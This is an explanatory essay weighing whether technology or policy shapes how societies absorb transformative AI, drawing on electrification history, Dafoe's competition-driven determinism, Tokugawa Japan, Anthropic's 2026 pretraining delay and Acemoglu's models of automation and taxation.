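# Does policy or technology determine how society absorbs transformative AI? Evidence from past industrial transitions

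## What the question asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who expect it disagree about what will determine its effects on work, wealth and government. Some think it will mainly be what the machines can do and what they cost, while others think it will mainly be how societies respond through taxes, labour law, schools, research funding and regulation. Historians have long had the same argument about steam, electricity and computers, and call the two positions technological determinism and social constructivism. Most of the evidence comes from those earlier cases.

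On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers published a statement of four sentences called "We Must Act Now". The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The statement makes three points, which appear in full in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026):

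- AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Many people could lose their jobs, and living standards could also rise a great deal.
- Economists, policymakers and people who lead technology companies should start at once to study these effects, and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people and benefiting society.

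More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed the statement at first, and within days the number was close to 2,000. The signatories included Paul Krugman on the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Korinek is on leave to run an economic research programme at Anthropic, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). The signatures show that worry is widespread, but not that economists agree on a forecast. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net gains, according to *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026).

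The signatories assume both that AI may transform the economy and that institutions can still steer the result. These assumptions are compatible only if a technology's power does not fully determine its consequences for people. Agrawal took that position in the organisers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), where he called it "not predetermined" whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth. Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI may give them only a few years.

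John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, rejected the second assumption. He wrote that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and he thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate who signed, argued that AI companies are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work, and that redirecting them therefore has to come first. Both men were talking about which kinds of AI get built. A government could follow Cochrane's advice and leave the inventors alone, and still do a good deal to influence who gains and who loses.

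### Terms

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on effects, a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences. One of Karnofsky's more concrete tests is whether an AI can do, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Karnofsky acknowledged that an AI can meet the definition or the test without meeting both. An AI able to do most jobs would transform little if law or custom kept it out of them, so whether an AI meets the definition depends partly on how society responds to it.

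Later writers tried to make the idea more precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. It separated three levels of change: practically irreversible change in one important domain, as nuclear weapons brought to war; change across many sectors, as electricity brought; and change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Only the last fits Karnofsky's definition. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) set a measurable threshold, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports as productivity growth of at least three to five times the historical average.

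Four other terms need fixing:

- The **technical trajectory** of AI is what AI systems can do, at what cost, and when.
- **Absorption** is the process by which a society adopts a technology, distributes its gains and losses, and adjusts its institutions.
- **Policy** means laws, taxes, public spending and regulation, together with the public bodies that carry them out.
- **Advance preparation** means laws, funds, plans, data or administrative capacity that a society puts in place before a disruption arrives.

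Besides policy, the choices of firms, unions and households affect how a society absorbs a new technology, as do wars and slumps. It would therefore be a mistake to credit policy with every outcome that the technology did not determine.

The technical trajectory and absorption can also move at very different speeds. For a September 2025 conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked economists to assume that a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed and to work out what would follow (introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*). One contributor, Ben Jones, found that even with unlimited machine intelligence, innovation would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposed a rough test of absorption. AI belongs with earlier technologies if labour markets, schools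 and law adapt to it within years, but probably does not if it overwhelms them within months.

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems can complete, largely on their own, many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades, and they write most of the code at the companies that develop them. More than a billion people use AI. Its effect on employment is less visible. Brynjolfsson's tracking project, which follows 4.6 million workers, showed in July 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was shrinking by more than 4% a year, while the labour market as a whole looked stable. What counts as "exposed" is also disputed. Lichtenberg cites an analysis by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, in which five measures of exposure differed most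 on the jobs that people usually call endangered, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. These changes are not yet on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

### Earlier transitions

Economists call a technology general-purpose if the whole economy comes to use it and it prompts further inventions. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) uses three features to describe one: it spreads to most sectors, it keeps improving and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Most technologies have a little of each, so the difference is one of degree. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) warns that economists' lists of such technologies may be too long, since there may not have been so many revolutions. Steam, electricity and computing are on nearly every list. *A New Industrial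 Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) argues that AI is likely to be another, partly because it offers a new method of invention.

The gains from such a technology tend to come late, because its users have to reorganise around it. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners who switched to electricity just used electric motors to turn the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the bigger change, which came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings, but they often needed a new factory to get the full benefit.

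| Transition | Main dates | When productivity gains appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised textiles and steam | 1770–1800: coal takes over from water power in Britain. 1825–1850: steam power spreads through textiles and railways | After 1830 |
| Electricity and mass production | 1882: a large central power station opens in New York. 1894: hydroelectric power starts at Niagara Falls. Around 1914: Ford's assembly line reaches full form | The 1920s in the United States |
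| Computing | 1952: a mainframe predicts the result of the US presidential election. 1971: Intel produces the microprocessor. From 1980: computers and telecommunications converge | Around 2000 |

The dates for steam and for the start of the convergence in computing come from Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, and most of the others come from Jovanovic and Rousseau. Kishtainy reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's gains came late because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy. British wages took even longer to catch up with output.

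The evidence is mixed on whether the table shows a steady acceleration, with AI as the next and fastest step. Computing delivered its gains sooner than steam had. But Jovanovic and Rousseau found that computing spread more slowly than electricity, although the price of computing fell at least a hundred times faster. They date the start of each era from the year when the technology reached 1% of use in the typical sector (1894 for electricity, 1971 for computing). One explanation they offer for the slower spread is that a rapidly falling price gives buyers a reason to wait. Rapid technical progress therefore does not guarantee fast diffusion, which is the spread of a technology from first use to general use.

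### Five questions, and how electricity answered them

To ask what "determines" the way a society absorbs a technology is to ask at least five things:

- **Arrival:** does the technology come into use at all?
- **Form:** which version of it do people build?
- **Speed:** how fast does it spread?
- **Distribution:** who gains and who loses?
- **Institutions:** which laws, public bodies and organisations follow?

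Technology may determine one of these and policy another. Electricity is a good test case because several countries adopted it at about the same time under different governments.

David and Wright compare how electric power spread through factories in three countries. By the end of the 1930s, it was about as common in British factories as in American ones, although David and Wright describe the two countries as differing in many economic conditions. Japanese industry had followed the American pattern closely since the mid-1920s, after a much shorter period of steam power. The technology's advantages seem to have mattered most in whether factories adopted it. But all three countries were industrial and wanted growth, so these cases cannot show whether a country that wanted to refuse electricity could have done so.

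Early electricity networks took different forms in the United States and Britain. American companies, especially in the Midwest, built large regional systems on alternating current. In Britain, small firms supplying direct current were still entering the business between 1900 and 1913, and only the North East had a regional network of the American kind. Both arrangements were physically possible, and a country could keep its own for decades if it bore the extra cost. Britain later moved to large stations and a national grid.

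**Speed.** Electricity provided less than 10% of the power in American manufacturing in 1900, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. The delay was partly economic, because owners had serviceable steam and water plants that were not worth scrapping, and partly political. David and Wright emphasize changes that let utilities largely escape regulation by town governments and helped investment flow into regional networks, after which power became much cheaper. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) found that North Carolina factories owned by corporations adopted electricity more readily than those owned by partnerships or individuals, probably because corporations could raise the money. Being near a hydroelectric plant also helped, but only within 30 kilometres. Only about 10% of American farms, which were far from the lines, had electricity by 1930.

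**Distribution.** Damron also found that factories that electrified paid higher average wages, but the best-paid workers gained more than the worst-paid, and the labour share (the part of output that goes to workers) fell. These factories may have been better run to begin with, which could explain some of the differences. Damron adjusted for many of their characteristics and got similar results from the smaller set of factories that could be followed over time. The economist Miguel Morin found that electrification reduced employment in the American concrete industry in the 1930s.

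It is harder to say how much of this the machines caused. After 1920, American industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. David and Wright link the rise mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which the First World War interrupted and Congress then ended by law, and they treat this as largely independent of electricity. Their comparison with Britain weakens the point, because British wages jumped too, and they attribute the shared jump to worldwide inflation and deflation. But American output per worker-hour grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, much faster than Britain's. They suggest schooling as one reason, since American high schools were producing the literate, adaptable workers that employers wanted for electrified factories, while British apprenticeship declined and nothing replaced it. The machines seem to have favoured skill in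 general, and public education affected how many people had it.

Large power stations could supply cheap electricity only if someone connected the lines over a wide area. Americans left this mostly to private utilities under state regulation, with holding companies in charge of regional networks. In Britain, Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and the country built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. The technology required coordination but did not determine who would provide it. That choice affected how quickly later changes came. British factories caught up with American ones within a few years of the grid, partly because Britain could copy technology that others had already developed, and partly because cheap power had reached its industrial districts.

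## How competition limits the choice to refuse a technology

Britain, the United States and Japan all wanted electric power, but a country that would rather do without a technology can usually hold out only until its rivals grow strong enough to overrule it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made this argument in an interview for 80,000 Hours.

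Dafoe distinguishes four ideas that often share the name technological determinism:

- Technological politics is the use of design for political ends. The planners of Paris's long, straight boulevards wanted cavalry to be able to reach a riot quickly. In New York, Robert Moses allegedly made bridges too low for buses, which kept people without cars, many of them African American, away from the beach.
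- Technological momentum is the inertia of a large system. Once Americans had spread their cities out for the car, a dense centre where people could walk became hard to create.
- Unintended consequences are effects that nobody foresaw. The political theorist Langdon Winner pictured societies adrift on a sea of them.
- Large-scale determinism is the claim that technologies and societies follow regular paths over long periods, whatever individuals want. Archaeologists find simpler societies the deeper they dig, and for decades the number of transistors on a chip rose so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead.

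Technological politics gives designers considerable power, and momentum makes early choices matter more than late ones, but large-scale determinism is the idea that casts doubt on a society's freedom to refuse a technology. For a long time it had no convincing explanation. Writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described technology almost as a being with its own will. Dafoe wanted to explain it through the ordinary actions of people and groups.

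### How one adopter puts pressure on the rest

His answer, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, has four steps:

1. A new technology becomes available. Every group is free to use it, change it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes that group richer or stronger in war.
3. The stronger group competes with the others for customers, capital and land, or threatens them.
4. The others copy it, or they lose resources to it until its way of life replaces theirs.

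Competition can force a society to adopt a technology without anyone intending it. An old argument against technological determinism was that technology only opens a door. Dafoe accepts this and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". The constraint tightens with scale. Two people in a workshop can build whatever they like, but they need money to spread their invention everywhere, and a whole civilisation also has to survive its neighbours. In his thesis, Dafoe placed the natural environment above both economic and military competition as a constraint, because a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its land.

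Wiblin objected that fear of a French invasion does not drive British housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined but said that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence governments. He added that people respond to competition before it arrives. Governments and firms imagine what a rival might do and adapt in advance, much as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel that imitates flight conditions instead of building planes to see which ones crash.

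Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to develop it first. Companies and governments that hold this belief will race even if it is mistaken and the advantage turns out to be small, so their racing is weak evidence of a large advantage.

Following the historian Thomas Hughes, Dafoe describes how Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its ideas of local democracy, until they became too expensive. He dates the change to the Second World War, but Britain had built most of its national grid by 1933. The example still shows a society giving up an arrangement it liked because of its cost, though it does not show that war was necessary.

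### Why close-up studies and long-run studies disagree

From about the 1980s, many historians and sociologists of technology turned against determinism. They studied how people had developed particular machines, and found rival designs, dead ends and inventors who did not know what they were making. The early history of the bicycle, for example, did not show that it had to look as it does now. Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell in a department known for this approach, where he heard that no serious scholar held the determinist view. He noticed that researchers who examine meetings and workshops tend to find that ideas and decisions matter, while those who compare centuries tend to find patterns that no decision seems to explain.

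Short and long studies of technology can reach different conclusions and both be right, because competition is hard to see over short periods. Wars, for example, are rare in any one decade but common over several centuries. A study of ten years of design work records all the variants that people tried, while a study of three hundred years mostly records the ones that survived. Dafoe compares this to the study of waves. Researchers who measure wind and thrown stones can explain every ripple and still miss the tide. They would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who noticed that the water rises with the Moon just because the colleague couldn't yet explain how.

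Taking the long view can also mislead, because anyone who looks only at survivors will tend to see their path as the only one possible. And when a factory owner buys a machine to keep up with competitors, historians can attribute the purchase to either competition or the owner's capitalist ideas, since it fits both explanations. Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had deliberately acted against competitive pressure.

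### Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe's example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Japan had cannon and firearms at the start of the period. In Dafoe's account, the shogunate gathered everyone who could make guns in one place and paid them not to, and the Japanese eventually forgot how. The samurai stayed at the top of a feudal order, and Japan had little to do with foreigners for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated their guns, gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return in a year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, and the new government sent people abroad to learn every industrial art they could. Within several decades Japan was contesting control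 of Asia with the Western powers.

Historians dispute the claim that Japan forgot the gun. The story reached most English readers through Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1995), which describes a return to the sword. Enomoto's *Overcoming Myths about Japanese Sword-Hunting and Firearms Control* (2018) challenges the popular belief that Japan's strict modern gun laws rest on centuries of successful disarmament. According to Samurai Archives, a reference site that draws on Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the shogunate tried to count the guns in circulation and confiscated many of them. Villages in Kōzuke province were still drawing up gun registers in 1838. Japan had therefore limited its guns and fallen far behind in making them, but it had never given them up. Dafoe's argument depends only on the gap that Perry exposed, which was real.

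Wiblin argues that Japan could hold back guns for so long because the sea protected it, and that the same policy on the steppes of Asia would have brought invasion much sooner. Peace at home probably mattered as well. *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (Howell, 2024) describes the fighting that accompanied the shogunate's collapse as the first large-scale conflict in the archipelago for two centuries. If Japanese lords had still been at war with one another, any of them could have gained by building better guns, and the rest would have had to follow. The shogunate could restrain the technology because it had authority over every competitor within reach, but it had no authority over American and European shipyards, whose steamships made the sea a much weaker defence.

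Dafoe chose Japan because it is an unusually clear case. In most others, societies adapt before anyone forces them to, or imitate richer neighbours out of admiration. Japan shows that the mechanism can work as he describes, but a single case chosen for its clarity cannot show how often it does.

### How long a society can hold out

How long a country can take to decide whether to adopt a technology depends mainly on how large an advantage the technology gives. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one that adopts the technology grows at rate *a* while the one that refuses grows at rate *r*. After *t* years, the adopter is larger by a factor of ((1 + *a*) / (1 + *r*)) to the power *t*. If growth is 3% a year against 2%, the adopter is about 2.7 times as large after a century. If it is 12% against 2%, the adopter is about 2.5 times as large after ten years, so a dispute over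 adoption that could have lasted about a century would have to be settled in about a decade.

The table assumes that the country that refuses grows at 2% a year.

| Adopter's growth per year | Years until the adopter is twice as large | Years until it is four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 71 | 142 |
| 6% | 18 | 36 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 |
| 12% | 7 | 15 |

The middle rows roughly match the growth threshold for transformative AI that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal proposed, assuming that productivity has historically grown by about 2% a year and that output grows as fast as productivity. AI has not yet made any economy grow at such rates.

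Protection from rivals gives a country more time to refuse a technology, but a rival's faster growth can shorten that time by much more. A country protected by a sea or a powerful ally may be safe against a rival four times its size, while an exposed country would have to give way to one twice its size. That doubles the time the protected country has. But if the rival adopts the technology and grows at 12% instead of 3%, the time falls to about a tenth.

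These sums are incomplete. Output is only a rough measure of power, and a country that refuses a technology may still gain by trading with countries that use it. Countries that fall behind also sometimes catch up. Japan modernised within decades of Perry's visit, and British factories eventually matched American ones in using electricity. Waiting can even do little harm if a country is able to copy the technology later and no rival conquers it or permanently takes its markets in the meantime.

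### The argument that AI's future is already written

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argued in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, answered it section by section in *Technocalvinism*, a title that likens the view to John Calvin's doctrine of predestination.

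The first premise of Barnett and colleagues' essay is that each technology depends on earlier ones and appears soon after they do, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

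These cases are good evidence that no single inventor was indispensable. Dafoe makes a similar point about AI. Some of the main ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to use them, and after that any doctoral student could have stumbled on what was missing. But people collect examples of simultaneous invention because they are striking, and these lists leave out inventions that came late. An essay in Asterisk describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them, in which some inventions appear long after their prerequisites. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old and water clocks are older still, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after Europeans had built mechanical clocks. A Soviet scientist made a working light-emitting diode in 1927, and American companies reinvented it in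 1962. Prerequisites set the earliest date at which an invention can appear. How soon it follows seems to depend on how many people are looking for it, and a great many people are looking for advances in AI.

The second premise is that societies with no contact arrive at the same solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues also say that distant peoples invented the wheel and writing separately.

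The wheel fits poorly with the idea that societies converge on the same technologies. Drago notes that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow. He also notes that the Greeks built a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. According to Asterisk, writing was invented independently three or four times, so it was no accident, but most societies got it from others. Societies seem to converge on broadly similar technologies, but not reliably on particular ones. After 1519, two societies with much in common met, and the one with the stronger weapons and ships took over the other. This supports Dafoe's mechanism better than it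 supports the essay's premise.

The third premise is that societies cannot hold back a technology that gives a large advantage. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but did not stop Protestantism. Although Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but gave up within five years.

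Two well-known cases suggest that societies can refuse a technology. Americans nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they had coal, gas and oil to use instead. Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the better test, because nothing else does what they do, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. That test is less clear than they suggest. Most industrial countries have never built nuclear weapons, and several of them rely on an ally's, which protect them much as the sea protected Japan. The second case is human cloning. Barnett and colleagues concede that it looks like a real counterexample, but reply that its benefits would take many decades to appear, so one generation of restraint reveals little. The reply is fair, but it weakens their argument. If people have left cloning alone for a generation after it became feasible, then technologies do not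 simply appear when their prerequisites exist.

Drago objects that the essay starts with a claim about technology in general and narrows it to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". He argues that nobody could refute the narrower claim, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up never offered a decisive advantage. He is right if they judge the advantage afterwards. But the claim could be tested if they measured the advantage beforehand, by looking at what the first adopters gained, and it would then be close to Dafoe's.

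Drago's most useful example is wind and solar power, which governments and investors funded until they could compete with coal. So whether a substitute exists, which is the essay's explanation for nuclear power, can depend on policy. Dafoe, however, suspects that people exaggerate how much early investment could have changed the way energy or cars developed, because some technologies were more practical than others at the time.

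Drago also asks why anyone would recruit for a cause that is bound to win. The authors have an answer, since they say their choice is between hastening automation and waiting for others to do it. But if they can hasten it, the timing is still open, and at growth rates like those in the table, a few years would matter a great deal.

### Invention does not fix the social effects

The essay moves from the claim that people will invent a technology to the claim that certain social structures "must emerge at given developmental stages". Its evidence bears mostly on the first claim. (Its prediction that tools which assist workers will lose to full automation is a claim about which form of AI people build, and depends partly on prices and taxes.)

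According to *Guns and Government* (2017), a comparison of Europe and Japan, historians broadly agree on how European warfare grew in scale after 1500 and how much more it affected society, but they disagree on whether guns were the main cause. Japan had guns too, yet after 1603 it had two centuries of peace under a government that rationed them. Similarly, Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed China far less than it changed Europe because casting thousands of characters was so laborious.

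Dafoe's mechanism leaves room for such differences, because competition works against an arrangement only to the extent that it weakens a society. Suppose two countries adopt a technology that would let each grow at 12% a year, and one of them taxes the gains to support people who lose their jobs, which lowers its growth by half a percentage point. Its economy would take about 155 years to fall to half the size of the other's. If it refused the technology and grew at 2%, this would take about seven years. If it adopted the technology but the tax lowered growth by five points, it would take about 15. Competition can therefore make adoption close to compulsory and still leave a wide choice over who benefits, so long as sharing the gains does not slow growth very much. Whether it does depends on the particular taxes and programmes, and cannot be determined from the history of invention.

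### Anthropic's delay

AI companies have less room to refuse a technology than countries do, because their rivals are closer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer to slow down together. Some have slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused its model training in the summer of 2026 after a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Anthropic temporarily slowed its work around the start of September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, rather than ad hoc decisions by individual firms.

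On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had taken the further step of delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical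 staff to projects such as alignment. The company kept selling its existing models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) thinks that figure is slightly too low, as he explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The figure is small largely because Anthropic's research continued while the training run waited, so it is a poor measure of how much one company could do by stopping altogether. It also does not measure whether six weeks of security work made the next model safer, which was the delay's stated purpose.

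Anthropic's other commitment may slow things more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. If the company kept doing this while AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model separately and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers lose little because the previous model, which they keep using, is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model with wide uncertainty.

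The delay shows that competition had not removed all of Anthropic's freedom. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not punish it at once, though a few hours of trading prove little. An outsider cannot easily tell how much the company gave up. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway.

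Amodei believes that restraint can spread through competition. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Here Dafoe's mechanism favours caution, because companies are competing for scarce skilled staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that its speed also pushes others to go faster.

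Amodei does not want Anthropic to stop alone. He calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposes a law that would bind every American company and include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Such a law would put American competitors under one authority, roughly as the shogunate did with Japanese lords, but Chinese companies would remain outside it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

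## How taxes, research funding and wages change which technologies are built

Even when competition forces a country to use AI, its engineers can still choose which kinds to build. A company could make software that helps a radiologist read more scans, or software that reads them without a radiologist. The economic theory of how inventors choose between such projects is called directed technical change. Inventors mostly work on what they expect to sell, so wages, prices, taxes and research grants can all influence what they invent.

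### What makes an invention pay

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that often oppose each other. The price effect draws inventors towards tools for making goods that are expensive, often because the workers who make them are scarce. The market size effect draws inventors towards tools that many people will use.

Suppose a country has *H* skilled and *L* unskilled workers, and each group uses its own kind of machine. In the version of the theory that Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, taught at MIT, the value of inventing a machine for skilled workers, relative to one for unskilled workers, is

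V_H / V_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

Here p_H and p_L are the prices of what each group makes, and β is labour's share of the cost of making it. If more people go to university, *H*/*L* rises and machines for skilled workers have a bigger market. But skilled workers then produce more, so p_H falls. The balance between the two effects depends on how easily one group's work can replace the other's. Under fairly general conditions, though, the new technology raises demand for whichever group has grown, relative to the other. If substitution is easy enough, that group's relative pay can rise too. This may be why American graduates' pay advantage grew over several decades while their numbers were also growing.

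The theory also implies that when labour becomes scarce and expensive, inventors develop machines that need less of it. In continental Europe, workers won large pay rises in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and the labour share rose. In the 1980s it fell below its starting point, a fall the economist Olivier Blanchard attributed to technologies that favoured capital. Acemoglu suggests that the pay rises may have led to those technologies. The order of events is consistent with this, but European economies changed in many other ways in those years.

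### Tasks, machines and wages

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) distinguishes machines that replace workers from machines that help them. It models production as a range of tasks from 0 to 1, ordered from those best suited to machines to those best suited to people. Machines do every task below a point θ, and people do the rest. Automation raises θ. A better machine for a task that machines already do leaves θ unchanged and tends to help workers, because cheaper output in one task raises demand for the others.

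In the simplest case, firms spend the same amount on every task, and total wages are

W = (1 − θ) × Y

where *Y* is output. New technology can then change wages in three ways:

- **Displacement:** machines take over tasks, θ rises, and workers get a smaller share.
- **Productivity:** the machines cut costs, *Y* rises, and firms want more people for the remaining tasks.
- **Reinstatement:** new tasks appear that people do better than machines, as programming did, and θ falls again.

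If output is 100 and workers receive 60% of it, total wages are 60. Suppose automation then cuts workers' share to 55%. Output would have to grow by 9% to keep wages at 60. If it grows by only 2%, wages fall to about 56. New tasks that bring workers' share back up to 58% would lift wages to about 59. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a machine "so-so" when it displaces workers but hardly raises output. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, attributes three decades of slower American employment growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for workers) and slower productivity growth.

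### Taxes on workers and machines

Taxes can make a so-so machine profitable. Suppose a worker costs a firm 100 before tax, and a machine that does the same job costs 110. If the government adds a tax of 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to that of the machine, the firm pays 125 for the worker or 115.5 for the machine. The firm saves 9.5 by automating, even though the machine uses 10 more in resources. The government collects 5.5 instead of 25, so the firm's whole saving comes from lost tax revenue.

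The tax difference affects the firm's choice only when the machine and the worker have similar costs. This firm would buy any machine that cost less than about 119 before tax, or less than 100 if the taxes were equal. A machine that cost 60 would replace the worker either way.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% in the 2010s, or 33.5% counting the benefits that people lose when they find work. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the tax reform of 2017. Half of the fall came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of a machine sooner. From 2018 they could deduct the full cost at once. Congress let that allowance shrink from 2023 and restored it in 2025.

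Acemoglu and colleagues put the tax rates of the 2010s into their model and looked for better ones. The best combination, 18.2% on labour and 26.7% on capital, raised employment by 4.0% and the labour share by 0.8 percentage points. They also kept the existing taxes and added a tax of about 10% on automating tasks that people do nearly as cheaply as machines. This raised employment by 1.1%. Output fell by only 0.1% because the machines that firms gave up had saved them so little money.

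The model also compares the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s with other reforms that would have cost the government the same revenue.

| Reform, starting from the taxes of 2000 | Change in employment | Cost per extra job |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the capital tax from 20% to 10% (what Congress did) | +1.0% | $162,851 |
| Cut the capital tax to 8.6% and tax marginal automation at 11.4% | +2.4% | $67,316 |
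| Cut the labour tax from 25.5% to 21.1% | +3.6% | $45,954 |
| Cut the labour tax to 18.2% and raise the capital tax to 26.7% | +5.1% | $32,378 |

These simulation results depend heavily on how much less people save and invest when a government taxes capital. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that if investors keep 1% more of their returns, the supply of capital grows by 0.65%, about as strongly as labour responds to pay. In the discussion printed with the paper, Robert Hall suggested that if capital responded without limit, the best capital tax would be around 10%, the rate the United States charged in the 2010s. Eric Zwick cited a study that put the response at 6 to 14%. Acemoglu answered that the best studies find about 0.7%.

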